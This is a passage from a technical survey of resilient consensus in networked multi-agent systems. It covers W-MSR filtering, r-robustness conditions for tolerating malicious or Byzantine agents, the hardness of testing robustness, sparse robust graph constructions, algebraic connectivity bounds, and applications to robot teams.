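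The second-neighbour ring is (2,2)-robust, so it tolerates any one malicious agent. It doesn't tolerate two with F = 2, because it isn't (3,3)-robust. The complete graph on eight agents tolerates three malicious agents.

*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) checks the theorem for F malicious agents in total using Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The paper supplies several missing steps and shows that the original statement was ambiguous. The theorem is about whether agreement is guaranteed for every choice of malicious agents and starting values. If a graph isn't (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, at least one choice prevents agreement, but others may not. On the "two groups" graph, for example, if one agent starts at 1 and the other seven at 0, every agent settles on 0.

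So a low r means that agreement could fail in the worst case, but it doesn't measure how often agreement would fail with random starting values.

### Why the highest and lowest groups must meet

The proof of sufficiency tracks the highest and lowest values among the normal agents, M(k) and m(k). Because no normal agent leaves the current range, M(k) never increases and m(k) never decreases. Both therefore converge, to limits A and a respectively, and the normal agents reach agreement exactly when A = a.

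Suppose instead that A is larger than a. Let the top group contain every agent with a value above A − ε₀ and the bottom group every agent with a value below a + ε₀, where ε₀ is small enough that the groups don't overlap. Each group contains at least one normal agent, because M(k) never falls below A and m(k) never rises above a.

(F + 1, F + 1)-robustness guarantees that some normal agent has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. Either every agent in one group has that many, including the normal ones, or at least F + 1 agents across the groups do, and at most F of them are malicious.

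Say this normal agent is in the top group. Its outside neighbours all have values of A − ε₀ or less. It discards at most F values below its own, so it must keep at least one of these, with a weight of at least α. The other values it uses are at most M(k), which is eventually below A + ε for any small ε we choose. Its next value is therefore at most

$$(1-\alpha)(A+\varepsilon)+\alpha(A-\varepsilon_0)=A-\bigl[\alpha\varepsilon_0-(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\bigr]$$

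If ε is small enough, the bracket is positive, and the agent has dropped below A by a definite amount. We then repeat the argument with slightly narrower groups. A normal agent that has left a group doesn't return, because it keeps a weight of at least α on its own value. At least one group loses a normal agent at every step, so after finitely many steps one group has none left. If the top group has none, every normal agent is below A, which is impossible because M(k) never falls below A. If the bottom group has none, a symmetric argument gives a contradiction.

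The converse is easier to prove. If the graph isn't (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, there are two groups with at most F well-placed agents in total, and each group has a member that isn't well placed. Let the well-placed agents be malicious and hold their starting values, with one group at 0, the other at 1 and all other agents in between. The normal agents in both groups then discard every value they receive from outside their own group, as in the "two groups" graph.

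### Attackers spread across a large network

If the only limit is that each normal agent has at most F malicious neighbours, the total number of malicious agents has no fixed limit, and they could include every agent with enough neighbours outside its group. The sufficient condition therefore rises to (2F + 1)-robustness. If a normal agent has 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group, at most F of them are malicious and the agent discards at most F values on that side, so it still uses at least one value from a normal outside neighbour.

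For every F, LeBlanc and colleagues construct a 2F-robust graph on which W-MSR with parameter F fails, so 2F-robustness isn't always enough. For F = 1, a longer second-neighbour ring also shows the problem. With 20 agents, each linked to the two nearest on either side, the ring is still 2-robust and still tolerates any single malicious agent.

Suppose agents 1, 6, 11 and 16 are malicious. Every normal agent has exactly one of them as a neighbour, so the attack is within the bound of one malicious neighbour per normal agent. Agents 1 and 6 always send 0, and agents 2 to 5 start at 0. Agent 2's only neighbour outside agents 1 to 6 is agent 20, and agent 5's is agent 7. Agents 2 and 5 discard the values from these neighbours if they are above 0, so agents 2 to 5 stay at 0. On the other side of the ring, agents 11 to 16 can stay at 1 in the same way, so the network never reaches agreement.

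The eight-agent ring is too small for this attack. If every normal agent has at most one malicious neighbour, the normal agents form a group that isn't 2-reachable, and in this ring such a group has at least seven members. That leaves at most one malicious agent, which the ring tolerates. The ring therefore withstands every attack under the local bound with F = 1 even though it isn't 3-robust, so the 2F + 1 condition can be stricter than a particular graph needs.

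### Byzantine agents and the partition condition

In *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, Vaidya, Tseng and Liang describe the graphs that tolerate up to F Byzantine agents in total. Their condition uses the same division as the one for exact agreement over private one-way links, with up to F suspects set aside and the other agents in groups L, C and R. For every such division, at least one of these must hold:

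- Some agent in L has at least F + 1 neighbours in C and R combined.
- Some agent in R has at least F + 1 neighbours in L and C combined.

For exact agreement, it is enough for the members of L or R to hear collectively from F + 1 different outside agents. With local filtering, a single agent must hear from all F + 1. In the "two groups" graph, the members of each half collectively hear from four outside agents, but each member hears from only one.

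To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails for some division. Let L start at 0, R at 1 and C somewhere in between, and let the suspects really be Byzantine. They send −1 to the agents in L and 2 to those in R. An agent in L then receives at most F values above 0 and at most F below it. If the high values are false, moving above 0 could take the agent outside the honest range, and if the low values are false, so could moving below 0. The agent can't tell which are false, so it has to stay at 0. The agents in R have to stay at 1 for the same reason.

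This argument applies to W-MSR and to every other rule that never takes a normal agent outside the normal range and computes an agent's next value only from its current value and the values it has just received. If the partition condition fails, the agents need memory, relayed messages or some other source of information, rather than a better filter.

The condition implies that there must be more than 3F agents and that each must have at least 2F + 1 neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues restate the full condition in terms of robustness, as shown in the last row of the table of theorems.

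The second-neighbour ring passes this test for F = 1. If we remove agent 8, then of any two separate groups among the remaining seven agents, one has at most three members. If that group includes agent 3, 4 or 5, that agent still has four neighbours, and at most two of them are in the group, so at least two are outside. Otherwise the group contains only agents from the line 6–7–1–2, each with three neighbours left. The group's first agent along this line has at most one neighbour in the group, so at least two are outside. The remaining graph is therefore 2-robust, and by symmetry the same holds whichever agent we remove.

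The table compares filtering with the exact methods from the previous section, for private links without signatures.

| Graph | κ | r | Malicious agents, filtering | Byzantine agents, filtering | Byzantine agents, exact methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-neighbour ring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete graph | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

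For Byzantine agents, local filtering costs nothing on four of these graphs. On the "two groups" graph, it gives up all of the tolerance.

With broadcast links, filtering again requires more of the graph than exact agreement does. LeBlanc and colleagues' results imply that an undirected (F + 1, F + 1)-robust graph has at least 2F links per agent and κ ≥ ⌊3F/2⌋ + 1. These are the two conditions that Khan and colleagues found for exact agreement on a common 0 or 1. So wherever filtering is certain to work against F malicious agents, exact agreement is also possible. The reverse is false, because the "two groups" graph meets both conditions for F = 2, but its agents can't reliably reach agreement by filtering even when all of them are honest.

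### Changing links and short relays

Moving robots lose and regain links. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that it is enough for a network to be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust at least once in every fixed number of steps, rather than at every step. In a simulation with 14 agents, they removed each one-way link with probability one half in nine steps out of ten. The normal agents still agreed despite one malicious agent, but more slowly.

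Letting agents relay their neighbours' values over a few links also eases the requirement. *Reaching Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Networks via Multi-Hop Relays* (2024) describes how the definition of r-robustness then counts independent paths from outside the group instead of direct neighbours. With two-link relays, agent 1 of the "two groups" graph has four such paths from the other half: 5–1, 6–2–1, 7–3–1 and 8–4–1, so a single malicious agent can no longer determine every value it receives from that half.

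*Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) uses relays in this way for agents that hold whole numbers, and gives necessary and sufficient graph conditions for both malicious and Byzantine agents. Relaying adds traffic, and agents must allow for relays that alter messages. Short relays are thus a compromise between filtering alone and the full exchange of reports needed for exact agreement.

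### How much a malicious agent can still influence

The final value is guaranteed to stay within the normal agents' starting range, but a malicious agent can still choose where in that range it falls. For example, a network of four agents with links between every pair is (2,2)-robust, so with F = 1 it tolerates one malicious agent. Suppose the three normal agents start at 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.33.

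If the malicious agent always sends 0, the two agents at 0 keep discarding the third agent's higher value and never move. The third agent's value falls to 0, which is the final result. If the malicious agent instead copies the highest normal value at every step, the two lower agents receive two high values and can discard only one. The result is then 0.5, the highest that any malicious strategy can produce.

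In a simulation of 14 agents by LeBlanc and colleagues, the best-connected agent was malicious and the normal agents started with values between 0 and 1. Under plain averaging, the malicious agent prevented agreement and drove the others out of that range. With filtering, the normal agents reached agreement within the range, but LeBlanc and colleagues note that the malicious agent could still have brought them to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and never changing it. This hardly matters for temperature readings that differ by half a degree, but it could matter for a position on a road, where the range of the normal agents' values might include the wrong lane.

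No method can completely remove this influence. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) points out that a malicious agent can change its own starting value and then follow the rule exactly. Nobody can detect this if only that agent knew the original value. Even methods that recover every agent's starting value then recover the false one, so the exact average of the honest values generally cannot be computed.

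### Honest agents that look like liars

Filtering also removes honest information. Suppose one agent of the second-neighbour ring reads 1 and the other seven read 0. The lone agent's neighbours discard its value at every step, so its reading has no effect on the result. Its own value falls to 0.25, then to 0.0625, and converges to 0.

Many agents can lose their influence in this way. On a second-neighbour ring of 1,000 agents, suppose every fifth agent reads 1 and the rest read 0. Each agent that reads 0 has exactly one neighbour that reads 1, and discards that neighbour's value. The network settles on 0, although 200 honest agents read 1 and the average reading is 0.2. If only those 200 agents had well-calibrated sensors, filtering would have removed all the correct readings.

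*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* gives a similar example for agents that seek the best compromise between their individual goals. All the agents are honest, but a minority has the value a as its goal and the rest have 0. If no majority agent has more than F neighbours from the minority, the agents settle on 0 and the minority's goals have no effect on the result. The loss from ignoring those goals grows with the size of the minority and the distance between a and 0.

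This filtering is a drawback in networks where an unusual reading may be the important one, such as the reading from a single sensor close to a fire. W-MSR suits sensors that all measure roughly the same thing, where an extreme value is more likely to be an error than a sign of a real event.

### Positions and other lists of numbers

Positions in a plane have two coordinates, so there is no single way to rank them from smallest to largest. Agents can filter each coordinate separately, but this weakens the guarantee. Suppose three honest robots stand at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Filtering by coordinate keeps their meeting point inside the unit square, but that square includes points outside the triangle between them, such as (1, 1). If there is an obstacle in that corner, the guarantee doesn't rule out a collision.

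To stay inside the triangle, each agent must find a point that lies among the honest positions no matter which F of the positions it receives are false. In d dimensions, such a point is certain to exist only if the agent has at least (F + 1)(d + 1) positions. Mathematicians have proved that this many is enough in up to eight dimensions. With one false position, the agent needs six positions in the plane and eight in space. Finding the point also takes more computation than sorting a list.

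### Choosing F

W-MSR agents don't need to know the graph, but they need a value for F, and setting it too low or too high is harmful. Suppose the agents in a complete graph of eight assume F = 1, but two of them are malicious and always send 100. Each normal agent discards one of the 100s and averages in the other. The normal agents move closer to 100 at every step, and their values are no longer guaranteed to stay within the honest range.

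If F is too high, honest agents may never agree. With F = 2, an agent on the second-neighbour ring can discard up to two values above its own and two below. Suppose agents 1 to 4 start at 0 and agents 5 to 8 start at 1. No agent has more than two neighbours in the other half, so every agent discards all the values that differ from its own, and none ever changes its value, even without an attack. F = 1 is the only useful setting on this ring, because F = 0 is plain averaging, which discards nothing.

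LeBlanc and colleagues also study a variant in which each agent assumes that at most a given fraction of its neighbours are bad. Agents with many neighbours then discard more values than agents with few. This suits networks with very unequal degrees, but someone still has to choose the fraction.

A designer therefore needs to estimate how many malicious agents the attacker will control and determine how much filtering the graph can tolerate, which is hard to compute for large networks. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* gives the upper limit as ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 malicious agents among n, which only very dense graphs reach.

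## Checking and building r-robust networks

κ is quick to compute even for a large graph, but r is much harder because the definition of r-robustness covers every pair of separate groups of agents. The number of such pairs roughly triples with each added agent. There are 3,025 pairs for eight agents, about 1.7 billion for 20, and about 3.6 × 10²³ for 50. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) checked robot networks pair by pair and stopped at 19 robots for this reason.

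### Why a fast test is unlikely

It is easy to confirm that a graph is not r-robust once someone points out two groups in which no agent has r neighbours outside its own group. Nobody knows a similarly short proof that a graph is r-robust. Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for every r ≥ 2. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore also solve many famous problems for which no such algorithm is known.

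The proof turns a logic problem into a graph. Each clause of the problem lists three true-or-false variables or their negations, and a solution must make at least one entry in every clause true and at least one false. For r = 2, the proof aims to build a graph that can be split into two groups, with no agent having more than one neighbour in the other group, exactly when the problem has a solution.

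The graph starts with two dense blocks of agents, True and False, which no such split can divide. Each variable x adds two agents, x and not-x, which share one neighbour in the True block and one in the False block. If x and not-x were both on the False side, their shared neighbour in the True block would have two neighbours across the split, and the same problem would arise in the False block if both were on the True side. So x and not-x must be on opposite sides, which gives x a truth value.

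Each entry in a clause has its own agent, linked to the matching variable agent. That variable agent already has one neighbour across the split, so the entry's agent must be on the same side as it. Extra agents keep a clause's three entries from all being on the same side. The definition of r-robustness also allows groups that leave some agents out, which Zhang and colleagues handle by joining three copies of the graph.

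### Exact and approximate tests

Integer programming searches the pairs more cleverly than a plain list does. Let a_i be 1 if agent i is in the first group and 0 otherwise, and let b_i do the same for the second group. Multiplying a by the Laplacian gives each member of the first group its number of neighbours outside the group, and gives everyone else zero or less. The graph's r is then the smallest t for which some a and b satisfy

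$$La\le t,\quad Lb\le t,\quad a_i+b_i\le 1,\quad \sum_i a_i\ge 1,\quad \sum_i b_i\ge 1,\quad a_i,b_i\in\{0,1\}$$

On the "two groups" graph, choosing agents 1–4 and 5–8 gives t = 1.

A solver assigns a few agents at a time and abandons any partial choice that can't improve on the best t so far. If it stops early, it still gives a range for r. The upper end comes from the best pair found so far, and the lower end comes from a relaxed problem in which agents can belong partly to a group. But the lower end starts at zero, because placing half of every agent in each group satisfies all the constraints with t = 0. This lower end rises only as the solver assigns more agents, which helps explain why exact methods work poorly on large networks.

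*A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives up some precision for speed. Its test picks a random sample of agents and tries every way of splitting it into two groups and a remainder. For each split, it assigns the other agents according to how many neighbours they have in each part of the sample, then checks whether the resulting groups show that the network lacks robustness.

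The test always accepts a graph that is (r + εn)-robust, and it rejects a graph that is not r-robust with a probability the user chooses. It can give either answer for graphs in between. With 1,000 agents, r = 10 and ε = 0.05, for example, it distinguishes 60-robust graphs from those that are not 10-robust. Every agent must have more than 2r + εn neighbours (70 in this example). Small groups then have enough outside neighbours, so only large groups need testing.

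For a fixed ε, the running time is proportional to the number of links, but halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent in the time bound. The test therefore suits dense networks but is useless for robots with four or five links each. According to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, heuristic and machine-learning estimates of r either lack guarantees or assume particular kinds of graph.

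Two quick checks can rule out high values of r. In an r-robust graph, every agent has at least r links, and the graph has at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links in total. A graph with 16 links therefore can't be 4-robust, since that takes at least 18. For sparse networks the second limit is very loose. With 1,000 agents and 3,000 links, it allows r = 45, while the first limit allows at most r = 6 because the agents average six links each.

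### Random networks are usually robust

In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, each pair of agents has a link with probability p, independently of all other pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as n grows, r-robustness appears at the threshold

$$p=\frac{\ln n+(r-1)\ln\ln n}{n}$$

This is also the threshold for κ ≥ r and for every agent to have at least r links. For 1,000 agents and r = 3, p is about 0.0108, which gives each agent an average of about 11 links. Connectivity alone requires about seven links per agent, and raising r by one adds about two more.

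The three thresholds coincide because large groups rarely fail to be r-reachable. A group of 100 agents fails only if all 100 have fewer than r neighbours outside the group. The most likely failure is a single agent with fewer than r links, which also keeps κ below r.

The formula describes very large networks, so a designer should aim well above the threshold it gives. At the threshold for n = 1,000 and r = 3, a network has on average about 1.4 agents with fewer than three links, and only about a quarter of networks have no such agents. With an average of 16 links per agent, the average number of such agents falls to about 0.015.

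Engineered networks may not resemble random ones, because their links depend on squad membership, building floor or radio range. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two rows of agents. Agents in the same row are all in range of each other, but the rows are so far apart that each agent can reach only the one directly opposite in the other row. This is the "two groups" graph, which has r = 1 at any size. The theorem shows that such layouts are rare among random graphs, but a designer can't use it to determine whether a particular network is one of them.

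When agents are spread along a line, such as cars on a road, and any two within a fixed range are linked, the graph is r-robust exactly when κ ≥ r, provided the line is more than three times as long as that range. For example, eight evenly spaced agents, each linked to the two nearest on either side where they exist, form a second-neighbour line with 13 links and κ = r = 2.

Joining the ends of the line with three more links produces the second-neighbour ring, which doubles the connectivity κ to 4 but leaves the robustness r at 2. The line already meets the stronger condition for tolerating one malicious agent, so the links don't improve that guarantee. They help against a Byzantine agent, because tolerating one requires every agent to have at least three neighbours and the agents at the ends of the line have only two.

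### Building robustness in

A designer who can choose the links can build an r-robust network without having to calculate r afterwards. If a graph is r-robust, it stays r-robust when a new agent links to any r of its agents. To see why, consider any two groups with no agents in common. If one contains only the new agent, that agent has r neighbours outside its group. Otherwise, the original graph already guarantees that some agent in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside its group, and adding the new agent removes none of them.

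To build a 3-robust network of 1,000 agents, a designer can start with five agents and nine links, then attach each of the other 995 agents to three existing ones. This guarantees 3-robustness with 2,994 links, compared with about 5,400 at the random-graph threshold. If new agents are more likely to attach to agents that already have many links, the result is a preferential-attachment network, which has hubs. Zhang and colleagues show that when such a network grows from an r-robust core, κ ≥ r again implies r-robustness.

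The rule also works if new agents only listen, but then the original core determines the outcome for all agents. Usevitch and Panagou analyse a more equal one-way design, in which agents form a ring and each listens to the k agents before it. This circulant graph is ⌈k/2⌉-robust regardless of the number of agents, so k = 5 gives r = 3.

To see why, take two neighbouring agents on the ring, i and i + 1, from different groups. Both listen to the same k − 1 agents, each of which is outside the group of at least one of them. Agent i + 1 also listens to agent i, which is outside its group. Their counts of neighbours outside their own groups therefore add up to at least k, so one of them has at least k/2 such neighbours. The total is still at least k if agents from neither group stand between the two, because those agents also count as outside neighbours.

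### The fewest links for the highest r

The complete graph reaches the highest possible r, ⌈n/2⌉, but some graphs reach it with about a quarter fewer links. One such graph with eight agents has four hubs, agents 1 to 4, each linked to all of agents 5 to 8, which makes 16 links. Every pair of hubs except agents 1 and 2 is also linked, which adds five more. Agents 5 to 8 have no links among themselves. This graph has r = 4 with 21 links, the fewest possible, while the complete graph has 28.

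Lee and Panagou (2024), in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*, derive the minimum number of links for an odd number of agents, n = 2r − 1. They first show that the graph must contain r + 1 agents all linked to each other, which takes r(r + 1)/2 links. Suppose these agents form one group and the other r − 2 form a second. The second group is too small for any agent in the first to have r neighbours in it, so r-robustness requires some agent in the second group to have r neighbours in the first.

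Now move that agent into the first group. The same argument applies to those left behind, so another agent needs r links of its own, and so on until the second group is empty. The total is

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2}+r(r-2)=\frac{3r(r-1)}{2}$$

*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* also finds the fewest links that a network of n agents needs to tolerate ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 malicious agents, which is the upper limit. If n is odd, the graph must be complete. If n is even, the designer can leave out a few links, but with 300 agents this is only 75 of the 44,850.

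| Graph on eight agents | Links | κ | r | Malicious agents tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-neighbour line | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two groups | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second-neighbour ring | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Four hubs | 21 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Complete graph without links 1–2 and 3–4 | 26 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Complete graph | 28 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Three graphs in the table have κ = 4, but their values of r range from 1 to 4. The four-hub graph has a high r because of both its extra links and its layout, in which each outer agent is linked only to hubs.

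A graph with the minimum number of links for its level of robustness falls below that level if it loses any link. In simulations with nine and ten agents, normal agents reached agreement despite two Byzantine or four malicious agents, depending on the graph, but failed to agree after one link was lost. Each comparison used one chosen link and one pattern of lies, so the simulations show that agreement can fail, but not how often. Where links are unreliable, it is probably better to build a few more than the minimum.

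### Links that come and go

LeBlanc and colleagues showed that a changing network needs to be robust only once in every fixed number of steps. But some networks are not robust at any single step. Suppose eight agents talk in pairs and change partners at each step, so that everyone has met everyone else after seven steps. Each agent hears one value per step and, with F = 1, discards it if it differs from its own. No agent ever changes its value, although the links from all seven steps together form the complete graph.

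When links are sometimes absent, agents can store the latest value from every neighbour they heard in the last T steps and filter the stored values. If each normal agent has at most F malicious neighbours in each window of T steps, the union of the links over that window has to be (2F + 1)-robust, as a fixed graph does. Some stored values are out of date, which slows agreement, but old values from normal agents still lie within the range of those agents' starting values. The agents need memory and a reliable upper limit on how long a link can be absent.

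An attacker may also move from one agent to another. Suppose the honest agents in a complete graph of eight have values between 0 and 10, and F = 1. The attacker takes over agent 8, sets its value to 100, then moves to agent 7. Agent 8 follows the rule again but still holds and reports 100, and agent 7 now sends 100 too. Each of the other six agents can discard only one of these two false values.

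The usual guarantee fails even though only one agent is malicious at any time. If agent 8 detects that it was compromised, it can send nothing for one step and replace its value with a filtered average of its neighbours' values. Otherwise, the designer has to choose F large enough to cover recently released agents as well.

### Robots on the move

Robots can avoid calculating r by choosing their neighbours geometrically. A Voronoi diagram divides an area into cells, each containing the points closer to one robot than to any other. Saulnier and colleagues prove that linking robots in adjacent cells always produces a (2,2)-robust graph, which tolerates one malicious robot.

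The main step of the proof relies on a robot's Voronoi neighbours forming a chain, each linked to the next. Suppose robot j is outside some group and has one neighbour inside it and another outside. Somewhere along the chain of j's neighbours, a member of the group is linked to a non-member. That member then has two neighbours outside the group, robot j and the non-member.

With more than four robots, the graph is (3,3)-robust if each robot also links to its neighbours' neighbours. It then tolerates two malicious robots in total, or one among the neighbours of each normal robot. In a formation of 19 robots in two lines, this raises the number of links from 35 to 66. Also linking each robot to those three hops away raises the number to 93 and makes the graph (4,4)-robust.

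Saulnier and colleagues simulated 100 stationary robots at random positions. Two of the robots sent constant values outside the range of the honest robots' values. Plain averaging failed, and the results of filtering depended on both F and the links between robots.

| Links | F = 1 | F = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voronoi neighbours only | Agreement within the honest range | One robot with two neighbours never moved |
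| Neighbours' neighbours as well | Drift towards a false value | Agreement within the honest range |

The first success was not guaranteed, because F = 1 covers only one malicious robot and there were two. Saulnier and colleagues suggest that it worked because no normal robot had both malicious robots as neighbours. The extra links connected more robots to both, so the better-connected network did worse with F still at 1.

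In another simulation, robots explored a hallway while one of them falsely reported that part of it was blocked. Under plain averaging, the others accepted the report and never explored that part. With filtering, they mapped the whole hallway, but one robot the paper follows needed 26 steps instead of 13 to complete its map. A robot that filters can't use a reading that only one neighbour has, so more than one robot must visit each place.

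The Voronoi guarantee assumes that robots in adjacent cells can always communicate, however far apart they are. Each robot also needs to know where the others are, and a malicious robot could lie about its position. If radios have limited range, the robots have to control their movements to maintain enough links.

Moving robots can keep their network r-robust by keeping its algebraic connectivity high, which guarantees a minimum r, but Saulnier and colleagues note that this often requires too many links for robots that have to spread out. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a more direct method. Control barrier functions limit the robots' movements to keep a chosen quantity, here the network's robustness, above a threshold. The robots can change neighbours freely as long as the network stays robust enough,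 which helps in narrow corridors where they can't hold a fixed formation. The paper reports tests in simulation and on physical robots.

A graph is strongly r-robust with respect to a set of leaders, chosen in advance, if every group without a leader is r-reachable. Fixing the leaders makes this property much easier to check than ordinary r-robustness. The test starts with the leaders and repeatedly adds any agent that has at least r neighbours already in the set. If every agent eventually joins, the graph is strongly r-robust. Otherwise, the agents left out form a group that isn't r-reachable. The test is useful only if the task has suitable leaders.

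### Relays and trusted agents

Relaying values over several links can replace some direct links, but the relay length needed depends on the graph. Two-link relays are enough to give agents in the "two groups" graph extra paths from the other half, but on the plain ring of eight they give no member of the group 1–4 a second independent path from outside the group. With three-link relays, agent 2 has two such paths, 8–1–2 and 5–4–3–2. The agents also need to know the routes within relay range.

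A few trusted agents can save even more links. Suppose no agent discards values from agent 1 or agent 5 of the "two groups" graph. These two are linked to each other, and every other agent is linked to one of them, so information always passes between the halves. With F = 1, the normal agents agree despite one malicious agent elsewhere, without any new links. In a star with a trusted hub, seven links are enough for the normal outer agents to agree with the hub, however many of the other outer agents are malicious. If F is high enough, the hub ignores all the outer agents' values, and every normal agent adopts the hub's starting value.

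Trusted agents must be ones that an attacker can't compromise, for example because they have protected hardware or constant supervision. If an attacker does compromise one, the other agents will use its values without filtering them. In the star, the attacker could then set the value of every other agent.

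## Algebraic connectivity and the limit on malicious neighbours

The algebraic connectivity λ2, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, determines how fast the slowest disagreement fades when agents average their values. It also reflects the width of the network's narrowest bottleneck, which connects it to the tolerance of malicious agents. λ2 is quick to compute even for thousands of agents, whereas r is not, so a lower bound on r calculated from λ2 is useful even when the true r is higher.

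### Speed and bottlenecks

In continuous time the slowest mode shrinks as e^(−λ2·t), so it falls to 1% of its initial size after about 4.6/λ2 time units. That is 7.9 units on the ring of eight, 4.6 on the star and 0.6 on the complete graph.

When agents average in steps, the largest eigenvalue λn matters too, because too large a step makes the fastest mode overshoot. With the safe step size ε = 1/λn, the slowest mode shrinks by a fraction λ2/λn at every step. The star has a higher λ2 than the ring, but its λn is also higher (8 versus 4), so its slowest mode takes 35 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size, compared with 30 on the ring.

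The connection with bottlenecks comes from another description of λ2. Take any values that add up to zero, and divide the sum of squared differences across the links by the sum of the squared values. The result is never less than λ2, and it equals λ2 for the slowest mode. Now suppose a group of m agents has ℓ links to the other n − m. Give each member the value n − m and every other agent the value −m. Only the ℓ outgoing links have a difference, which is n, and the squared values add up to nm(n − m). So

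$$\lambda_2\le\frac{n\,\ell}{m(n-m)}$$

The two halves of the "two groups" graph have four links between them, so the right-hand side is 8 × 4/16 = 2, which equals λ2. Two four-agent arcs of the second-neighbour ring have six links between them, which gives a limit of 3, slightly above the true λ2 of 2.586.

### Why λ2 and κ can disagree

On every graph that is not complete, λ2 ≤ κ, because removing an agent lowers λ2 by at most 1, and some set of κ removals disconnects the graph and brings λ2 down to 0. The bound of 1 follows from taking the slowest mode of the graph that remains after one removal and giving the removed agent the value 0. Restoring the agent then adds only the squared differences across its own links, which total no more than the sum of the mode's squared values.

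*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* states this inequality for all graphs, but it does not hold for complete graphs. For example, the complete graph on eight agents has λ2 = 8 and κ = 7.

| Graph on eight agents | λ2 | κ | r guaranteed by λ2 | True r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.586 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two groups | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
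| Second-neighbour ring | 2.586 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Four hubs | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Complete graph | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The star has a higher λ2 than the ring but a lower κ, and the gap in λ2 grows with size. With 100 agents, λ2 is still 1 on the star but only 0.004 on the ring, while κ is still 1 on the star and 2 on the ring. The 100-agent ring has a severe bottleneck because only two links join its halves, but no single crash can split it.

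### From λ2 to r-robustness

Consider a group with at most half of the agents. Then n − m is at least n/2, and the inequality above becomes

$$\frac{\ell}{m}\ge\frac{\lambda_2}{2}$$

The left-hand side is the average number of outgoing links per member. Its lowest value over all such groups is the graph's isoperimetric constant. *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks* (Moradi Shahrivar, Pirani and Sundaram, 2015) proves that a graph is r-robust if this constant is greater than r − 1. If the members of a group have more than r − 1 outgoing links on average, at least one member has r or more. Of any two separate groups, at least one contains no more than half of the agents, and that group is therefore r-reachable.

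A graph is therefore r-robust whenever λ2 > 2(r − 1), which means its robustness is at least ⌈λ2/2⌉. The table shows that this lower bound is exact for all five original graphs. For the second-neighbour ring, λ2 is 2.586, which is greater than 2, so the ring is 2-robust and we no longer need the earlier proof that tracked which agents a group must contain.

The limit is too low for the four-hub graph, where λ2 guarantees only r = 2 although the true value is 4. It is also too low for longer second-neighbour rings, even though they remain 2-robust. With nine agents λ2 is 2.12, which still guarantees r = 2, but it falls to 1.76 with ten agents and 0.48 with 20, which are too low to do so. Lengthening the ring slows averaging, but it doesn't change how many outside neighbours the agents at the edge of a group have.

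The argument is also weak because it uses the average number of links that agents have out of their set, while r-robustness needs only one agent with at least r such links. Moradi Shahrivar and colleagues describe a network of four equal sets of agents in a row. Every agent in the first set is linked to every agent in the second, and every agent in the third to every agent in the fourth. Each agent in the second set has t links to the third, and vice versa. If the sets are large enough, this network is t-robust. But half the agents on each side of the middle have no links across it, so the average is only t/2, and the isoperimetric constant can't exceed that.

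### Networks made of several layers

Moradi Shahrivar and colleagues also study networks made of k layers with n agents each, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. Links within a layer can follow any pattern, and each pair of agents in different layers has a link with probability p. For large n, they prove that the network is r-robust if p is slightly above

$$\frac{\ln n+(r-1)\ln\ln n}{(k-1)\,n}$$

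With two layers, this is the same as the previous section's formula for a random graph of n agents. For 1,000 agents per layer and r = 3, each agent needs about 11 links to the other layer.

If p is more than a fixed factor above ln n/((k − 1)n), λ2 and the isoperimetric constant grow in proportion to np, as does r in a network with links only between layers. Adding links inside the layers can't lower any of the three. For these networks, λ2 gives a fair estimate of r, up to a constant factor. Below the threshold this isn't guaranteed, because some agents probably have no links to other layers, and λ2 is zero if any of those agents also has no links within its own layer.

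### Keeping λ2 high in a team of robots

Saulnier, Saldana and colleagues designed a control policy that keeps a moving team's connectivity above a critical threshold. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) applies the same idea to drones. W-MSR, the rule that discards extreme values, needs a (2F + 1)-robust graph to guarantee tolerance of F malicious neighbours per normal agent. By the limit above, λ2 > 4F ensures that the graph is robust enough.

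On a 20-by-20 square lattice that wraps around at the edges, however, λ2 is 0.1, far below the 4 needed for F = 1. Saldaña, Guerrero-Bonilla and Kumar point out that when radio range is fixed, raising λ2 bunches the robots together. Lee and Panagou object that controlling λ2 mainly raises connectivity and doesn't address robustness directly.

If the robots can detect attackers and ignore them, about half as much connectivity is enough. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks for Resilient Cooperation of Multi-Robot Systems* (2024) shows that if λ2 is above 2F, the remaining robots stay connected after the attackers are removed, provided each remaining robot had at most F attackers among its neighbours. The paper measures connectivity over a window of time because the links between robots form and break.

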